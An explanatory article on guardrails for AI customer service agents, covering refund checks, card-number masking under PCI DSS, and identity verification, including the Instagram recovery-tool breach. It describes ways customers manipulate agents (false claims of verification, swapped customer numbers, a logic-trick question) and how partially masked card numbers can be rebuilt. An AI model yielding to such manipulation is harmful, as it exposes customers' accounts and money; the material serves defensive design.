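# Hard-coded and judgment-based guardrails for customer service agents

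## How customer service agents are constrained

A customer service agent is an AI system that talks with a company's customers and can act on the company's systems. It can look up an order, issue a refund, move a flight booking or open an insurance claim. It is built on a language model, a program trained to continue text. Earlier chatbots mostly answered questions, so the worst they could usually do was answer wrongly. In *When AI Agents Can Act, Permission Rules Are the New Guardrails*, the e-commerce specialist Patel describes a change in risk from content problems, such as a wrong answer about the returns policy, to operational problems, such as a wrong refund.

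Companies limit what customer service agents say and do with protections usually called "guardrails". Patel uses that word only for controls on what the agent says and calls controls on what it does "permission rules", but common usage covers both. Some guardrails are a few lines of ordinary code. Others depend on what a customer meant or what is fair, so a model or a person has to decide. Much of the difficulty in building an agent is choosing which kind to use.

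### One refund request, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a customer writes to an online shop, "The kettle from my last order arrived cracked. Can I have my money back?"

A program around the model combines this message with the company's instructions (the prompt, which often includes the refund policy), the earlier conversation and a description of the available tools into one long text. The model continues that text with either a message for the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request to a company system, such as get_order with an order number. The surrounding program recognises the tool call, runs it against the company database and adds the result to the text. The model then runs again on the updated text, which now includes the price, the delivery date and the payment method.

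The model may request a photograph of the crack. It then produces another tool call, issue_refund, with the order number and an amount of $39. Unlike the order lookup, which only read a record, this call is state-changing because it moves money. The program passes it to the payment system, which returns a confirmation, and the model writes a reply promising the money within five days.

The model never touches the database. It produces text, and a program either acts on that text or rejects it. The payment system might also refuse a bad request, but a company cannot count on this. One example is τ²-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers under a written company policy. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some tasks require the agent to refuse and others require it to change the records correctly. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an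 LLM Agent?* (2026) notes that the airline policy states twice that the booking system does not check its own cancellation rules, so a forbidden cancellation goes through if the agent requests it. Real booking and order systems are probably often like this, since their designers expected trained staff to use them.

### Five places for a protection

The easiest place to put a constraint is the prompt. A shop might write "Refund only within 30 days of delivery. NEVER make exceptions", which the model receives as text alongside the customer's complaint. No code checks the dates. Training has made the model likely, but not certain, to follow company instructions over a customer's pleading, and capital letters may make it likelier still. The model also has to find the delivery date, count the days, and keep giving the instruction enough weight through twenty messages from an angry customer who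 may have a good story. However strict the wording, the model applies the instruction by judgment, which is easy to miss because the instruction is worded as a rule.

A company can also limit the data and tools the agent receives. An agent without a refund tool cannot issue refunds, even if someone persuades it to try, and an agent that receives a card number with most digits masked cannot repeat the full number. Patel proposes setting the agent's authority separately for each action, using six modes. At the lowest level, the agent may only read. At higher levels, it may recommend an action, draft one, carry out low-risk actions alone, or carry out riskier ones after approval or verification. In the remaining mode, it stops and hands over to a person. The same agent could then look up any order freely but need approval for every refund. Such limits are blunt, because an agent with no refund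 tool also cannot help customers who are owed a refund.

A program can check each tool call before it reaches the company database. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* adds such a check to the τ²-bench airline test by changing a single function that every tool call already passes through. Before a state-changing call runs, code compares it with 16 rules and the current database, and if the call is vetoed, the agent gets an ordinary error message. A language model drafted the rules from the policy document, but code applies them. *PolicyGuard* (2026) instead uses a separate language model call to read the conversation and the policy, then allow or block the proposed action. When it blocks an action, the program removes the agent's attempted turn and returns an error with advice on how to fix the problem, so the agent can, for example, ask for a missing confirmation and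 try again. The airline code reads only the call and the database, while a model reviewer can also read the conversation, which matters if the policy requires the customer to have agreed to a fee and no database field records the agreement.

The agent's replies need their own check, since a reply can cause problems even when the agent calls no tools. Code can search a draft for a string of sixteen digits, but it is much harder to write code that determines whether "don't worry, we'll make this right" promises a refund.

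The final constraint is escalation, in which the agent hands a case to a staff member. Patel's reasons for escalating include high-value orders, payment issues, and emotional or ambiguous situations. Code can identify a high-value order by comparing its total with $500, but recognizing that a customer is distressed requires interpreting the message. In either case, the staff member then uses their own judgment to resolve it.

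### Hard-coded and judgment-based checks

A hard-coded check is run by ordinary code and gives the same verdict for the same inputs, regardless of the model's output. A judgment-based check depends on interpreting language or circumstances, and either a model or a person can make it. Most of the five places can hold either kind. The exception is the prompt, which can hold only judgment-based checks because only the model applies its instructions.

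A hard-coded check is consistent by definition, but it isn't necessarily correct. If the code uses the dispatch date when the policy means the delivery date, it will consistently turn away eligible customers. Each of these refusals is a wrongful block, meaning a refusal of an action that the policy permits.

A hard-coded check still depends on the model's judgment if the model supplies its inputs. Suppose issue_refund has a field for the reason, and the code allows late refunds only when the reason is "defective". The code applies this rule exactly, but the model chooses the reason after reading a customer's account of a kettle. A check is hard-coded in a useful sense only if its inputs come from a source the conversation can't change, such as the delivery record.

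*LEANGUARD* (2026) takes the part of the τ²-bench policies that it calls the "tool-enforceable subset" and expresses it in Lean, a programming language that also lets a computer verify proofs. The subset comes to 45 rules over 43 tools, and the rest of the policies still need some other protection. People reviewed and corrected the rules by hand, but two are stricter than the written policy, so even careful coding can block calls that the policy allows.

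Many systems will benefit from using both kinds of guardrail at once. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe from a maker of workflow software, shows a simple way to combine them, using content moderation as its example. A model classifies a user's post as safe, needing review, or to be blocked, and gives its reasoning. Code then searches the post for email addresses, phone numbers and banned words. In the example, the model rates a friendly product comment "safe", but the code finds an email address in it, so the final verdict is "block". The program keeps the model's original reasoning in the final verdict so that an auditor can later see the disagreement.

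Under the same arrangement, a model reviewer in the kettle case might weigh whether the photograph shows damage in transit, while code would refuse any refund above the price paid, however convinced the reviewer was. In Temporal's recipe, code can change the model's verdict from "safe" to "block", but not from "block" to "safe". The code can therefore catch some wrongful approvals, but it does nothing for a customer whom the model wrongly refuses.

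### Rules, standards and what they cost

Lawyers have argued for much longer over a similar choice, between rules and standards. A rule fixes the outcome in advance, such as by letting a buyer return goods "within 30 days". A standard, such as "within a reasonable time", leaves someone to judge the outcome case by case. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares them by cost. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to settle the content beforehand. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for the person deciding how to act and for the official who later judges the act. How often cases come up therefore matters a great deal, because the lawmaker bears the cost of writing a rule only once, while the cost of applying a standard recurs with each case.

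A hard-coded rule pays for itself after *F* / (*j* − *r*) cases, where *F* is the one-off cost of writing the rule, *j* is the cost per case of judging and *r* is the cost per case of running the rule.

In an invented example, a shop spends $9,000 to write and test a hard-coded refund check that costs almost nothing to run. Having a staff member decide instead costs $3 a case. The check breaks even after 3,000 requests, which takes three months at a thousand requests a month. A grand piano dealer with twenty requests a year would need 150 years to break even, so it should let a person decide.

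If a model reviews requests at 5 cents each, a hard-coded rule breaks even after 180,000 requests. If the model also wrongly approves one request in 200, at an average loss of $50, its errors add 25 cents a request and the break-even point falls to 30,000. The rule will also make mistakes, on cases its writer did not foresee. If those mistakes also cost an average of 25 cents a request, the break-even point returns to 180,000, and if they cost more than 30 cents, the rule never recovers its development cost. When model review is this cheap, the result depends mostly on the cost of errors on each side, which is harder to estimate than the cost of development.

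Kaplow also distinguishes when the content is settled, before or after the event, from how detailed it is. People often confuse the two. A refund policy with forty exceptions is still a rule if the company wrote all forty down beforehand. So a policy's complexity is not in itself a reason to leave a decision to judgment, though it may be a reason to budget more for *F*.

More drafting cannot remove all the ambiguity from a rule. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have a core of clear cases and an unclear edge. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car, so somebody has to choose. Even "within 30 days of delivery" is unclear if the courier leaves a parcel with a neighbour who is away for a week. Code will still return an answer, because the database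 has a date in its delivery field. Whoever decided what the courier's scanner writes into that field made the choice, possibly without knowing that it would determine refunds.

### What the model developers say

The companies that train the underlying models also have to choose between rules and judgment in guiding model behaviour generally, and two of them publish their reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules. It grants that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate. It holds that they make most sense when errors would have severe consequences, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would reward manipulation. Anthropic reserves its own "hard constraints"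 for a few behaviours with much higher stakes than a refund. But a refund agent seems to fit the condition about manipulation well, since a customer can get money by telling it the right story.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers (here, the company deploying the agent) can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. For grey areas, the Spec lists considerations to weigh. OpenAI argues that more intelligent models will still need written rules, because intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make.

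The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says it is reorganised around five values to help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority among instructions fundamentally unchanged. One change is relevant to agents that move money. OpenAI moved the principle about controlling side effects from the root level, which users and developers cannot override, to the user level, where a user's explicit instruction can override it. Mowshowitz says this may change little in practice. Even so, a shop would be unwise to treat the model's tendency to avoid drastic actions as a fixed limit.

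OpenAI's "hard rules" are also not hard-coded checks in the sense defined above, because the model applies them as a result of training. OpenAI said in March that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports the same admission about the October version. OpenAI describes monitoring and policy enforcement as further layers outside the model. If a model does not always follow its developer's firmest written rules, there is no better reason to expect it to always follow a shop's 30-day rule.

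### Three questions to ask of any condition

For a given condition in a company's policy, the choice of protection turns largely on three questions.

- **Are the deciding facts in the company's records?** The kettle's delivery date is, and code can read it there. The crack is known only from the customer's message and a photograph, so someone or something has to interpret them.
- **Can the company state the condition without words such as "reasonable"?** "Within 30 days" passes, subject to Hart's warning about what counts as delivery. "Damage beyond normal wear" does not, and replacing it with a list of damage codes only moves the judgment to whoever picks the code.
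- **Can the company undo a mistake?** A wrong note on an account takes a minute to correct. Money sent to a fraudster's card may never come back, and a missed flight has left. Where reversal is impossible the check has to come before the action, and if the first two answers are also no, there is a good case for a staff member making the decision. Where reversal is cheap, a company can let a model judge and correct the errors afterwards, provided that someone looks for them.

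## Masking payment card numbers

Payment card numbers are about the easiest thing for a company to protect with code, because they follow a published format and the company can specify which digits to hide without leaving anything to judgment. The code has to mask the number before a stranger can read it, because the company cannot undo the disclosure afterward.

The rules come from the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the PCI Security Standards Council publishes for businesses that handle card payments. The long number on a card is its primary account number, or PAN, and usually has 16 digits. The first six or eight are the bank identification number (BIN), which identifies the institution that issued the card. BINs had six digits until 2017, when a revised international standard moved to eight because the supply was running short, according to Sutcliffe, in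 *What’s in a Number?*

### Display, storage and security codes

Under requirement 3.4.1 of PCI DSS, a screen or report may show at most the BIN and the last four digits of a card number, unless the company has a documented business justification for showing more. Requirement 3.5.1 covers stored numbers, and the PCI Security Standards Council's *How can an entity meet PCI DSS requirements for PAN masking* lists four ways to make them unreadable: truncation, encryption, index tokens and one-way hashes.

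Masking and truncation look identical on a screen, but the Council's *What is the difference between masking and truncation?* warns against using the words interchangeably. Masking only hides digits on display. The company may still hold the full number, and someone with the right access can unmask it. Truncation deletes the middle digits from the record, and nobody can restore them without another copy of the number. Tokenisation replaces the number with a token, which a separate system can match to the real card when a payment needs it. A shop whose screens show only "1111" can meet the display rule and still break the storage rule if it stores the full number in an unencrypted database.

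If get_order returns the full card number and only the chat window masks it, the agent's model still receives all 16 digits and can copy them into an email or an account note.

PCI DSS is stricter about the three- or four-digit security code printed on the card. A merchant may ask for the code to authorise a payment, but once the bank has approved or declined the payment, requirement 3.3.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1* bans the merchant from storing the code, even encrypted. Only card issuers and companies that support them may store it if they have a business need. The standard tells assessors to check transaction logs, debugging logs and crash files as well as databases, so saved chat transcripts and records of the model's input must not contain the code either.

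The ban applies even if the merchant holds no card numbers. The Council's *why is storage of sensitive authentication data (SAD) after authorization not permitted* explains that a criminal could steal card numbers and email addresses from one shop and security codes and email addresses from another, then use the email addresses to match the codes to the card numbers.

### Keeping the number away from the agent

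The safest design never gives the model the number. In the kettle case, it could work like this:

1. At checkout, the customer types the card number into a form run by the payment provider.
2. The provider stores the number and gives the shop a token and the last four digits.
3. When the customer later asks for a refund, the agent calls get_order and receives "Visa ending 1111", with no full number and no token.
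4. The agent calls issue_refund with the order number and $39.
5. The shop's payment code finds the token for that order, and the provider returns the money to the card.

The refund goes through without the model's text ever containing more than four digits of the card number, so no customer can talk the agent into revealing the rest. AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model* recommends much the same arrangement, in which the company's interface provides only masked numbers and the services behind it use tokens. The token should also stay out of the model's text if anyone could use it to start a payment.

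The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* advises companies to limit the sensitive data they give an AI system, and to use tokens, single-use card numbers or truncated numbers where the system needs payment data. It also says to expect attempts to manipulate any AI system open to the public, including attempts to get other users' details. These principles are guidance, but companies subject to PCI DSS must still comply with it when they use AI.

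### Finding card numbers in text

Even if the company keeps card numbers out of its tools, a customer may type one into the chat, as in "Please refund it to 4444 3333 2222 1111." A filter then has to catch the number before the company stores the message or sends it to the model.

*Masking card numbers in messages*, from the customer service software maker Zendesk, documents one such filter and uses this test number as an example. The filter first looks for a run of 13 to 19 digits, with or without spaces and hyphens. A programmer could write that as the pattern `\d(?:[ -]?\d){12,18}`, which matches one digit followed by 12 to 18 more, each with an optional space or hyphen before it. The test number matches because it has 16 digits.

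The filter then applies the Luhn algorithm, a checksum that card networks use to catch typing errors. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. If the number is valid, the total is a multiple of ten.

| Digits | After doubling | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 4444 | 8, 4, 8, 4 | 24 |
| 3333 | 6, 3, 6, 3 | 18 |
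| 2222 | 4, 2, 4, 2 | 12 |
| 1111 | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 6 |
| | **Total** | **60** |

The test number passes. If the customer had typed 7 instead of 4 as the third digit, that digit would have doubled to 14 and counted as 5 rather than 8. The total would have been 57, and the filter would not have masked the mistyped number.

Finally, the filter compares the number's length and first digits with those used by known card networks. Visa numbers start with 4, so the number passes again. The filter replaces all but the last four digits, and the model receives "Please refund it to `************1111`."

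The Luhn check does not prove that a number belongs to a card, and it was never meant to. Whatever the first 15 digits are, the last digit adds between 0 and 9 to the total, and exactly one of those ten values makes the total a multiple of ten. One in ten random digit strings therefore passes.

This can cause trouble for a shop with 16-digit order numbers that start with 4. Of the ten order numbers from 4000001234567890 to 4000001234567899, only the last passes the Luhn check, so the filter masks only that one. The agent receives it as `************7899` and can't find the order. The shop may take a while to work out why, since the failures seem random.

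Zendesk's filter skips a number with three or more letters directly in front of it, so the shop could avoid the problem by writing its order numbers as "ORD4000001234567899". But the same exception lets "Visa4444333322221111" through. To avoid masking phone numbers, the filter skips numbers that start with a plus sign, and it also skips numbers inside web addresses. Each exception prevents some mistaken masking but lets some real card numbers through. Zendesk tells customers that a similar feature in its chat product is not guaranteed to find every card number or to leave other numbers alone.

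### How much the visible digits give away

With the first six and last four of 16 digits on display, six digits stay hidden. That leaves 10⁶, or a million, combinations. Luhn cuts these to 100,000, because once someone has picked five of the hidden digits, only one value of the sixth gives a valid total. (This also works if the sixth is one of the doubled digits, since doubling and subtracting 9 turns the ten digits into ten different results.)

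| Digits a reader can see | Hidden digits | Combinations | Left after Luhn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 4 of 16 | 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 100,000,000,000 |
| First 6 and last 4 of 16 | 6 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| First 8 and last 4 of 16 | 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| First 10 and last 4 of 16 | 2 | 100 | 10 |

The move to eight-digit BINs cut the number of possible card numbers behind the maximum permitted display by a factor of a hundred, to a thousand. That is still a lot for a thief who has to try each one on a payment page that locks after a few failures, but a thief who can test guesses privately can easily try them all. If a company keeps both a truncated number and a plain hash of the full one (a scrambled value that is always the same for the same input), a program can hash all thousand candidates and see which one matches. Sikich's *How the Eight-Digit BIN Mandate Impacts PAN PCI DSS Compliance*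 repeats the standard's warning that rebuilding the number from the two is "relatively trivial". The Council now requires any hash generated after 31 March 2025 to use a secret key, without which a thief can't run the comparison.

The last row of the table comes from an example by Sutcliffe. One system keeps the first eight and last four digits, while another keeps the first ten and last two. Each keeps 12 digits, which is allowed for most 16-digit cards. Anyone who can read both has 14 digits and only ten valid candidates for the other two. The Council no longer counts such a number as truncated. A customer service agent could easily combine the two versions, since companies often connect an agent to several systems. Checking each tool's output separately would not reveal the problem.

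### What the filter misses

Zendesk's filter scans each message as it arrives. If a customer sends "4444 3333" and then "2222 1111", neither message has the 13 digits needed for a match, but the model receives the whole conversation and so has the full number. A company could scan recent messages together, but it may already have stored the first half of the number. The combined scan could also wrongly match an order number followed by a phone number.

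Unusual formats also get through. A number with dots between the groups doesn't fit a pattern that allows only spaces and hyphens, and "four four four four" contains no digits. Spelled-out numbers are likely to be common with voice agents, depending on how the speech recognition software writes numbers. A filter for message text also misses the number in a photograph of a card, unless another program reads the text in the image first.

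According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Are audio/voice recordings permitted to contain sensitive authentication data?*, a company that keeps a spoken security code in a call recording after authorisation breaks the storage ban. The company should suppress the audio while the customer gives the code or, failing that, delete the code immediately after authorisation. If it has a legitimate reason why it cannot securely delete the code, the Council expects extra controls, including an annual risk assessment.

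Security codes are also hard to detect in a chat. A card number has a checksum and a known prefix, but "123" could be a security code, a house number or a price. A filter can look for "CVV" nearby, but this works only if the customer writes it. This is a good reason to collect security codes on a separate payment form and never in the conversation.

Some customers will type their card details without being asked. The Council's *What should a merchant do if cardholder data is accidentally received* allows a company either to secure the channel to the full standard or to take measures to stop people from using it for card data. Staff should also avoid leaving the card number in a reply to a customer's email. An agent's replies need the same protection, because a model may repeat a number to confirm it. The program also sends the earlier conversation to the model on every turn, so a number that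 the filter misses once is sent again with each later message.

Filtering a card number sooner gives it less chance to spread. Gladly's *Automatic Redaction of Credit/Debit Card Numbers* describes a filter that runs in the customer's browser after they press Enter, so any number it recognises never reaches the company's servers. This filter uses Luhn as well, and Gladly also says it may miss some numbers.

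### Names, addresses and other personal data

Customers also type names, addresses and medical details, which have no checksum. Companies find these with detectors that are at least partly statistical, meaning they have learned from examples what a name or place usually looks like.

In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested three personal-data detectors on 100 tidy and 560 messy pieces of invented text. The messy text had typos, abbreviations, run-on sentences and mixed languages. The detectors were spaCy, a trained language tool; Presidio, Microsoft's detector, which uses patterns for fixed formats and spaCy for names and places; and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. On the messy text, Presidio found 78% of the personal data it was set up to detect and Qwen found 79%. All three found fewer than half of the locations. The scoring was generous, because it counted an item as found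 even if the detector caught only part of it.

Presidio found 90% of card numbers in tidy text but only 70% in messy text. Qwen's rate fell from 100% to 54%, largely because it labelled card numbers as US social security numbers, which may not matter to a company that masks both. Presidio's misses are a bigger problem for the case for hard-coded guardrails, because Presidio finds card numbers with patterns. A hard-coded filter can miss a lot if its patterns don't match what people type.

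A company can find and fix gaps in a pattern more easily than in a statistical detector. Zendesk can publish a list of the formats that its filter skips. If dotted card numbers cause problems, a programmer can add them to the pattern and write a test to make sure that they match from then on. But spaCy missed invented town names such as "Salaston" and "Kellieborough" because they weren't in its training data, and nobody can list every name it will miss. Retraining may help, although Zafar and Nowaczyk warn that fixing one kind of failure can make another worse.

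*PIIBench* (2026) reports an even worse result, with Presidio finding none of 23 card numbers. The test data may partly explain this. Nine in ten randomly generated card numbers fail the Luhn check, and a filter that uses the check is right to ignore them. Companies should therefore test their filters with numbers that pass.

Larger language models seem much better than Presidio at finding data without a fixed format. In *REDACT* (2026), Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio found 2% of details that people had given only in part. A large model is probably a useful second check for this kind of data, though both models missed about a quarter of the most sensitive items.

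Detectors can also mask too much. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) ran Presidio on tutoring conversations full of numbers, and only about a quarter of what it flagged was personal data. Customer service chats may have the same problem because they contain many prices, dates and tracking numbers. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) measures how many useful business terms survive as well as how much personal data leaks. It also points out that support tickets often mention people who aren't in the company's records. Code can search for an exact match to the account holder's name, but it can't do this for a customer's sister or neighbour because their names aren't on file.

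Zendesk automatically masks card numbers in its own products but only suggests redactions for other personal data. Zendesk's *Automatically detecting sensitive information for redaction* notes that these suggestions don't work on tickets handled by AI agents.

### Who needs to see more, and how much

Even for card numbers, someone has to decide who has a business need to see more than the BIN and last four digits. The Council expects a company to document why a person or role needs the extra digits, get management's approval, and keep the document for an assessor. Stanford UIT's *Primary Account Number (PAN) Policy for Masking & Displaying the PAN Digits* lists the approved roles, and every other role sees only the masked number. People judge each role once, and code applies their decision to every lookup.

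The agent should not decide during a conversation whether to reveal a full card number. A tool that revealed the number whenever a customer had "a good reason" would have the same weakness as a refund check that relies on a reason chosen by the model. The Council's AI guidance also says that AI systems should not give management-level approvals, so an agent should not be able to add itself to the list of those allowed to see full numbers.

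The limit in requirement 3.4.1 is a maximum, and Sutcliffe advises companies to show only as many digits as they need. The last four digits are normally enough for a verified customer who wants to know which card will receive a refund. Two random cards have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing the same last four digits, and if a customer's cards do, the agent can add "Visa" or "Mastercard" instead of showing the BIN. A staff member tracing a payment to the card's issuing bank may well need the BIN, but probably not the last four digits.

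The number of digits an agent may show can also depend on the country. Some laws limit what a printed receipt may show more strictly than PCI DSS does, and the standard does not override them. A company that lets its agent send copies of receipts should check those laws before hard-coding the number of digits.

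## Checking identity before opening or changing an account

Masking limits how much of a record an agent can reveal, but even a masked record should go only to the right customer. Before the agent reads out a booking or changes an email address, the company has to establish who is in the chat. It usually already has code for this in its website's login system. The customer enters a password and then a second proof, such as a code from their phone. This is called multifactor authentication. The agent can rely on the result of that login instead of judging for itself who the customer is.

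### How the gate works

Suppose a rail customer opens a chat and asks, "What time does my train leave on Friday?"

1. The agent calls get_bookings. The program around the model finds no verified login for this chat, so it returns an error instead of running the call.
2. The agent sends a link to the login page. The customer's password and code go to the login system and never enter the chat.
3. The login system writes in the session, which is the company's temporary record of the visit, that customer 58213 logged in at 14:05.
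4. The agent calls get_bookings again. The program takes the number 58213 from the session and fetches only that customer's bookings.

Nothing the customer types in the chat counts as proof of identity. "Your colleague already verified me" may be true and may convince the model, but the message doesn't change the session, so the tool stays blocked. The authentication rule must exempt the tools that carry out the login. At least one coded policy has blocked its own login tools by failing to do this.

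The fourth step is safe only because the program supplies the customer number. Many tools instead have a field for that number and let the model fill it in. A customer who has correctly logged in as 58213 can then write, "Sorry, my number is 58214", and the model may well use that number and show them a stranger's trip. This can also happen by accident, if the model miscopies a digit or takes a number from a forwarded email. The best fix is to remove the field so that the model can't choose the customer. If an older system needs the field, the program can overwrite whatever the model put there.

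Booking numbers are harder to handle, because a customer with three trips has to be able to say which one to cancel. The model passes the booking number to the tool, so code must look up the booking and check that it belongs to the customer in the session. If it doesn't, the tool should return "no such booking", as it would for an invented number. Otherwise, a stranger could learn which numbers are real by trying them one after another.

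*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance for programmers, describes a faulty design in which an agent acts for one user but connects to company systems under a single powerful identity that can open everyone's records. Only the model's choices then keep one customer from seeing another's data. OWASP recommends that each action run with that user's permissions and that the company's systems, rather than the model, decide whether to allow it. Google gives app developers similar advice in Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list of risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

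A company can also require more proof of identity before riskier actions. Anyone may see the timetable, but customers must log in to see their bookings. Before changing an email address, the company could ask for a new code even if the customer logged in twenty minutes ago, since they may have walked away from a shared computer. Changes to contact details deserve the strictest check because the company sends password resets to them, so whoever changes the address can later take over the rest of the account.

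Journey Beyond, the Australian company that runs the Ghan and Indian Pacific trains, uses a gate of this kind. Its rail agent answers questions about wheelchair access, meals and what a trip includes, and can use the customer's booking to do so. iTnews' *Journey Beyond finds safer path to customer AI with agentic agents* (2026) reports that the company requires multifactor authentication before the agent discloses personal information. When a customer is ready to book, the agent gives them a link. Journey Beyond's four agents handled more than 15,000 conversations in their first year, and over 80% of enquiries needed no follow-up. Those figures cover both general and personal questions, so they don't show how many customers failed authentication or gave up on it.

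### When the agent judges the answers

An agent can also check identity by asking for a postcode, a date of birth and the name of a first pet, then deciding whether the answers are good enough. Telephone staff have worked this way for decades, and it helps customers who have forgotten their passwords. But the program has to give the model the correct answers for comparison before the caller has proved their identity, and a persistent caller may coax out a hint. The model also has to decide what counts as a match, and an answer such as "Rex, or it might have been Max" could come from a forgetful customer or from a stranger making two guesses.

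Journey Beyond's head of technology, Madhumita Mazumdar, saw a harmless version of this problem while testing an earlier chatbot for a safari park. She asked whether she would see a tiger, and the chatbot correctly said no. When she asked whether she would see one if a zebra were equal to a tiger, it said yes. The platform the company later bought answered the same question correctly. That is encouraging, but it is only one question, and a thief can try hundreds.

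Suppose a model wrongly accepts a stranger's answers in 1% of conversations. If the attempts are independent, a stranger who tries 200 times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of getting in at least once. If the stranger instead has to guess a random six-digit code, with three guesses per attempt, the chance over 200 attempts is about 0.06%, and a wrong code fails no matter what the stranger writes to the agent. The real risk is higher than 0.06%, because thieves seldom guess codes when it is easier to trick a customer into reading one out.

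A company that needs security questions can have code compare the answers, count the attempts and return only "pass" or "fail" to the model. The model then can't leak the stored answers or choose to accept a wrong one. A stranger who knows the answers can still pass, and people post their birthdays and pets' names online.

### Instagram's recovery tool

Customers who can't log in need another way to prove who they are, and that route is an obvious target. In 2026, people used an AI-assisted support tool to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that locked-out users could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. Because of a bug in a separate piece of code, the system did not properly check that the address they gave matched the one on the account, and it sent links to addresses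 unconnected to the account.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give a total of 20,225 people affected. Meta discovered the breach on 31 May, more than six weeks after it began on 17 April. Meta calls its Nebraska count an upper bound because some of the people who reset passwords may have been the accounts' real owners. The total is probably an upper bound for the same reason.

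Meta maintains in its letter that the AI tool itself "worked properly". The company has an interest in blaming a bug, and The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* treats the case as manipulation of the model. It also cites the security idea of a "confused deputy", a helper that has more power than the person asking and uses it on that person's behalf. If Meta is right, nobody had to manipulate the model, and the case is weak evidence of how easily a customer can persuade an agent. On either account, the missing protection was a hard-coded one. Comparing two email addresses takes no judgment, and the company needed to do it on every route to a password reset, including the new one.

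A second check, two-factor authentication, seems to have limited the damage. Meta says the strangers could log in only where the owner had not turned it on, but The Decoder reports that they bypassed it entirely. Meta's account is probably better evidence because it comes from a formal notice to a state official, although Meta is not a neutral source.

Meta switched off the tool on the day it found the problem, cancelled the outstanding links and made users of the affected accounts authenticate again. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery routes on its other platforms.

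Meta was also under pressure for keeping genuine owners out of their accounts. On 28 April, eleven days after the breach began, Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation into complaints from people who could not recover hacked or disabled accounts. CityNews' *Facebook owner signs undertaking with Canada privacy czar for easier account recovery* (2026) reports 60 complaints and describes users who lost their photos and messages and couldn't reach a human. That is a tiny number relative to Facebook's user base, though most people who lose an account probably never write to a regulator.

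In its *Compliance Letter to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026), Meta admits no wrongdoing but agrees to make the recovery route for hacked accounts easier to find and to require only "necessary and appropriate" personal information for appeals. That standard still leaves someone at Meta to decide how much proof is enough. Asking for more proof keeps out more thieves but also locks out more owners.

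### Cases that a login cannot settle

A login shows that someone has the customer's credentials, but not who that person is, whether they have authority to act, or whether they understand what they are doing. The agent therefore has to recognise some cases to pass to a staff member. At Journey Beyond, customers currently have to ask for the transfer themselves. A newly widowed customer, for example, may not know that she needs to ask. The company wants its agent to notice when it has reached its limits, which Mazumdar says is harder than it seems because the AI's answers sound confident even when its data is insufficient.

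A thief can claim to have lost the phone that receives the login codes, just as a real customer would. Hard-coded rules can accept a backup code the customer saved earlier or send a request to another device already on the account. They can also send a warning to the old address and delay any changes. If the customer has neither a backup code nor another device, the company can ask for a passport and check that it hasn't expired and that the name matches. Deciding whether the face matches the photograph and whether the rest of the story is believable requires judgment.

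Judging faces and voices remotely is getting harder. In PYMNTS's *The Next Fraud Frontier Is the Impostor Who Passes Every Check* (2026), Tim Joslyn of the payments company Paymentology argues that voice authentication has already failed and that selfies and videos are becoming less reliable too. His company co-produced the research, so some of this may be marketing, but his argument is a good reason for companies not to reopen an account based on a voice or video alone. A company can sometimes help the customer while her account stays locked. If her train leaves in an hour, staff at the station can compare her passport with the passenger list and let her board.

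A **power of attorney** is a document in which one person authorises another to act for them. In England and Wales, for example, an attorney must register a lasting power of attorney with a public office before using it. A staff member can check the registration, the attorney's identity, which matters the document covers, and whether two attorneys must act together. The company should then give the attorney a separate login, so that the session records both the customer and the attorney, and code can block anything outside the recorded powers. If the attorney uses the customer's password instead, code cannot apply those limits.

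Some conditions can't be checked against a database field. For example, a son with power of attorney may ask to move $20,000 from his mother's savings to his own account, either to repay himself for her care or to take the money for his own use. Even if the power of attorney covers the account, someone has to judge whether the payment is in her interests. An agent can collect the receipts for a staff member to review.

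A similar problem arises when customers delegate to software. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) describes customers giving AI assistants access to their bank accounts, sometimes by sharing their login details with a service that connects the two. Banks have trouble telling whether an assistant has gone beyond what the customer authorised. Many now allow certain AI tools only limited, read-only access, which code can enforce regardless of what the customer asked for. A separate login for each assistant would let the bank identify it, but not tell whether it had understood its instructions.

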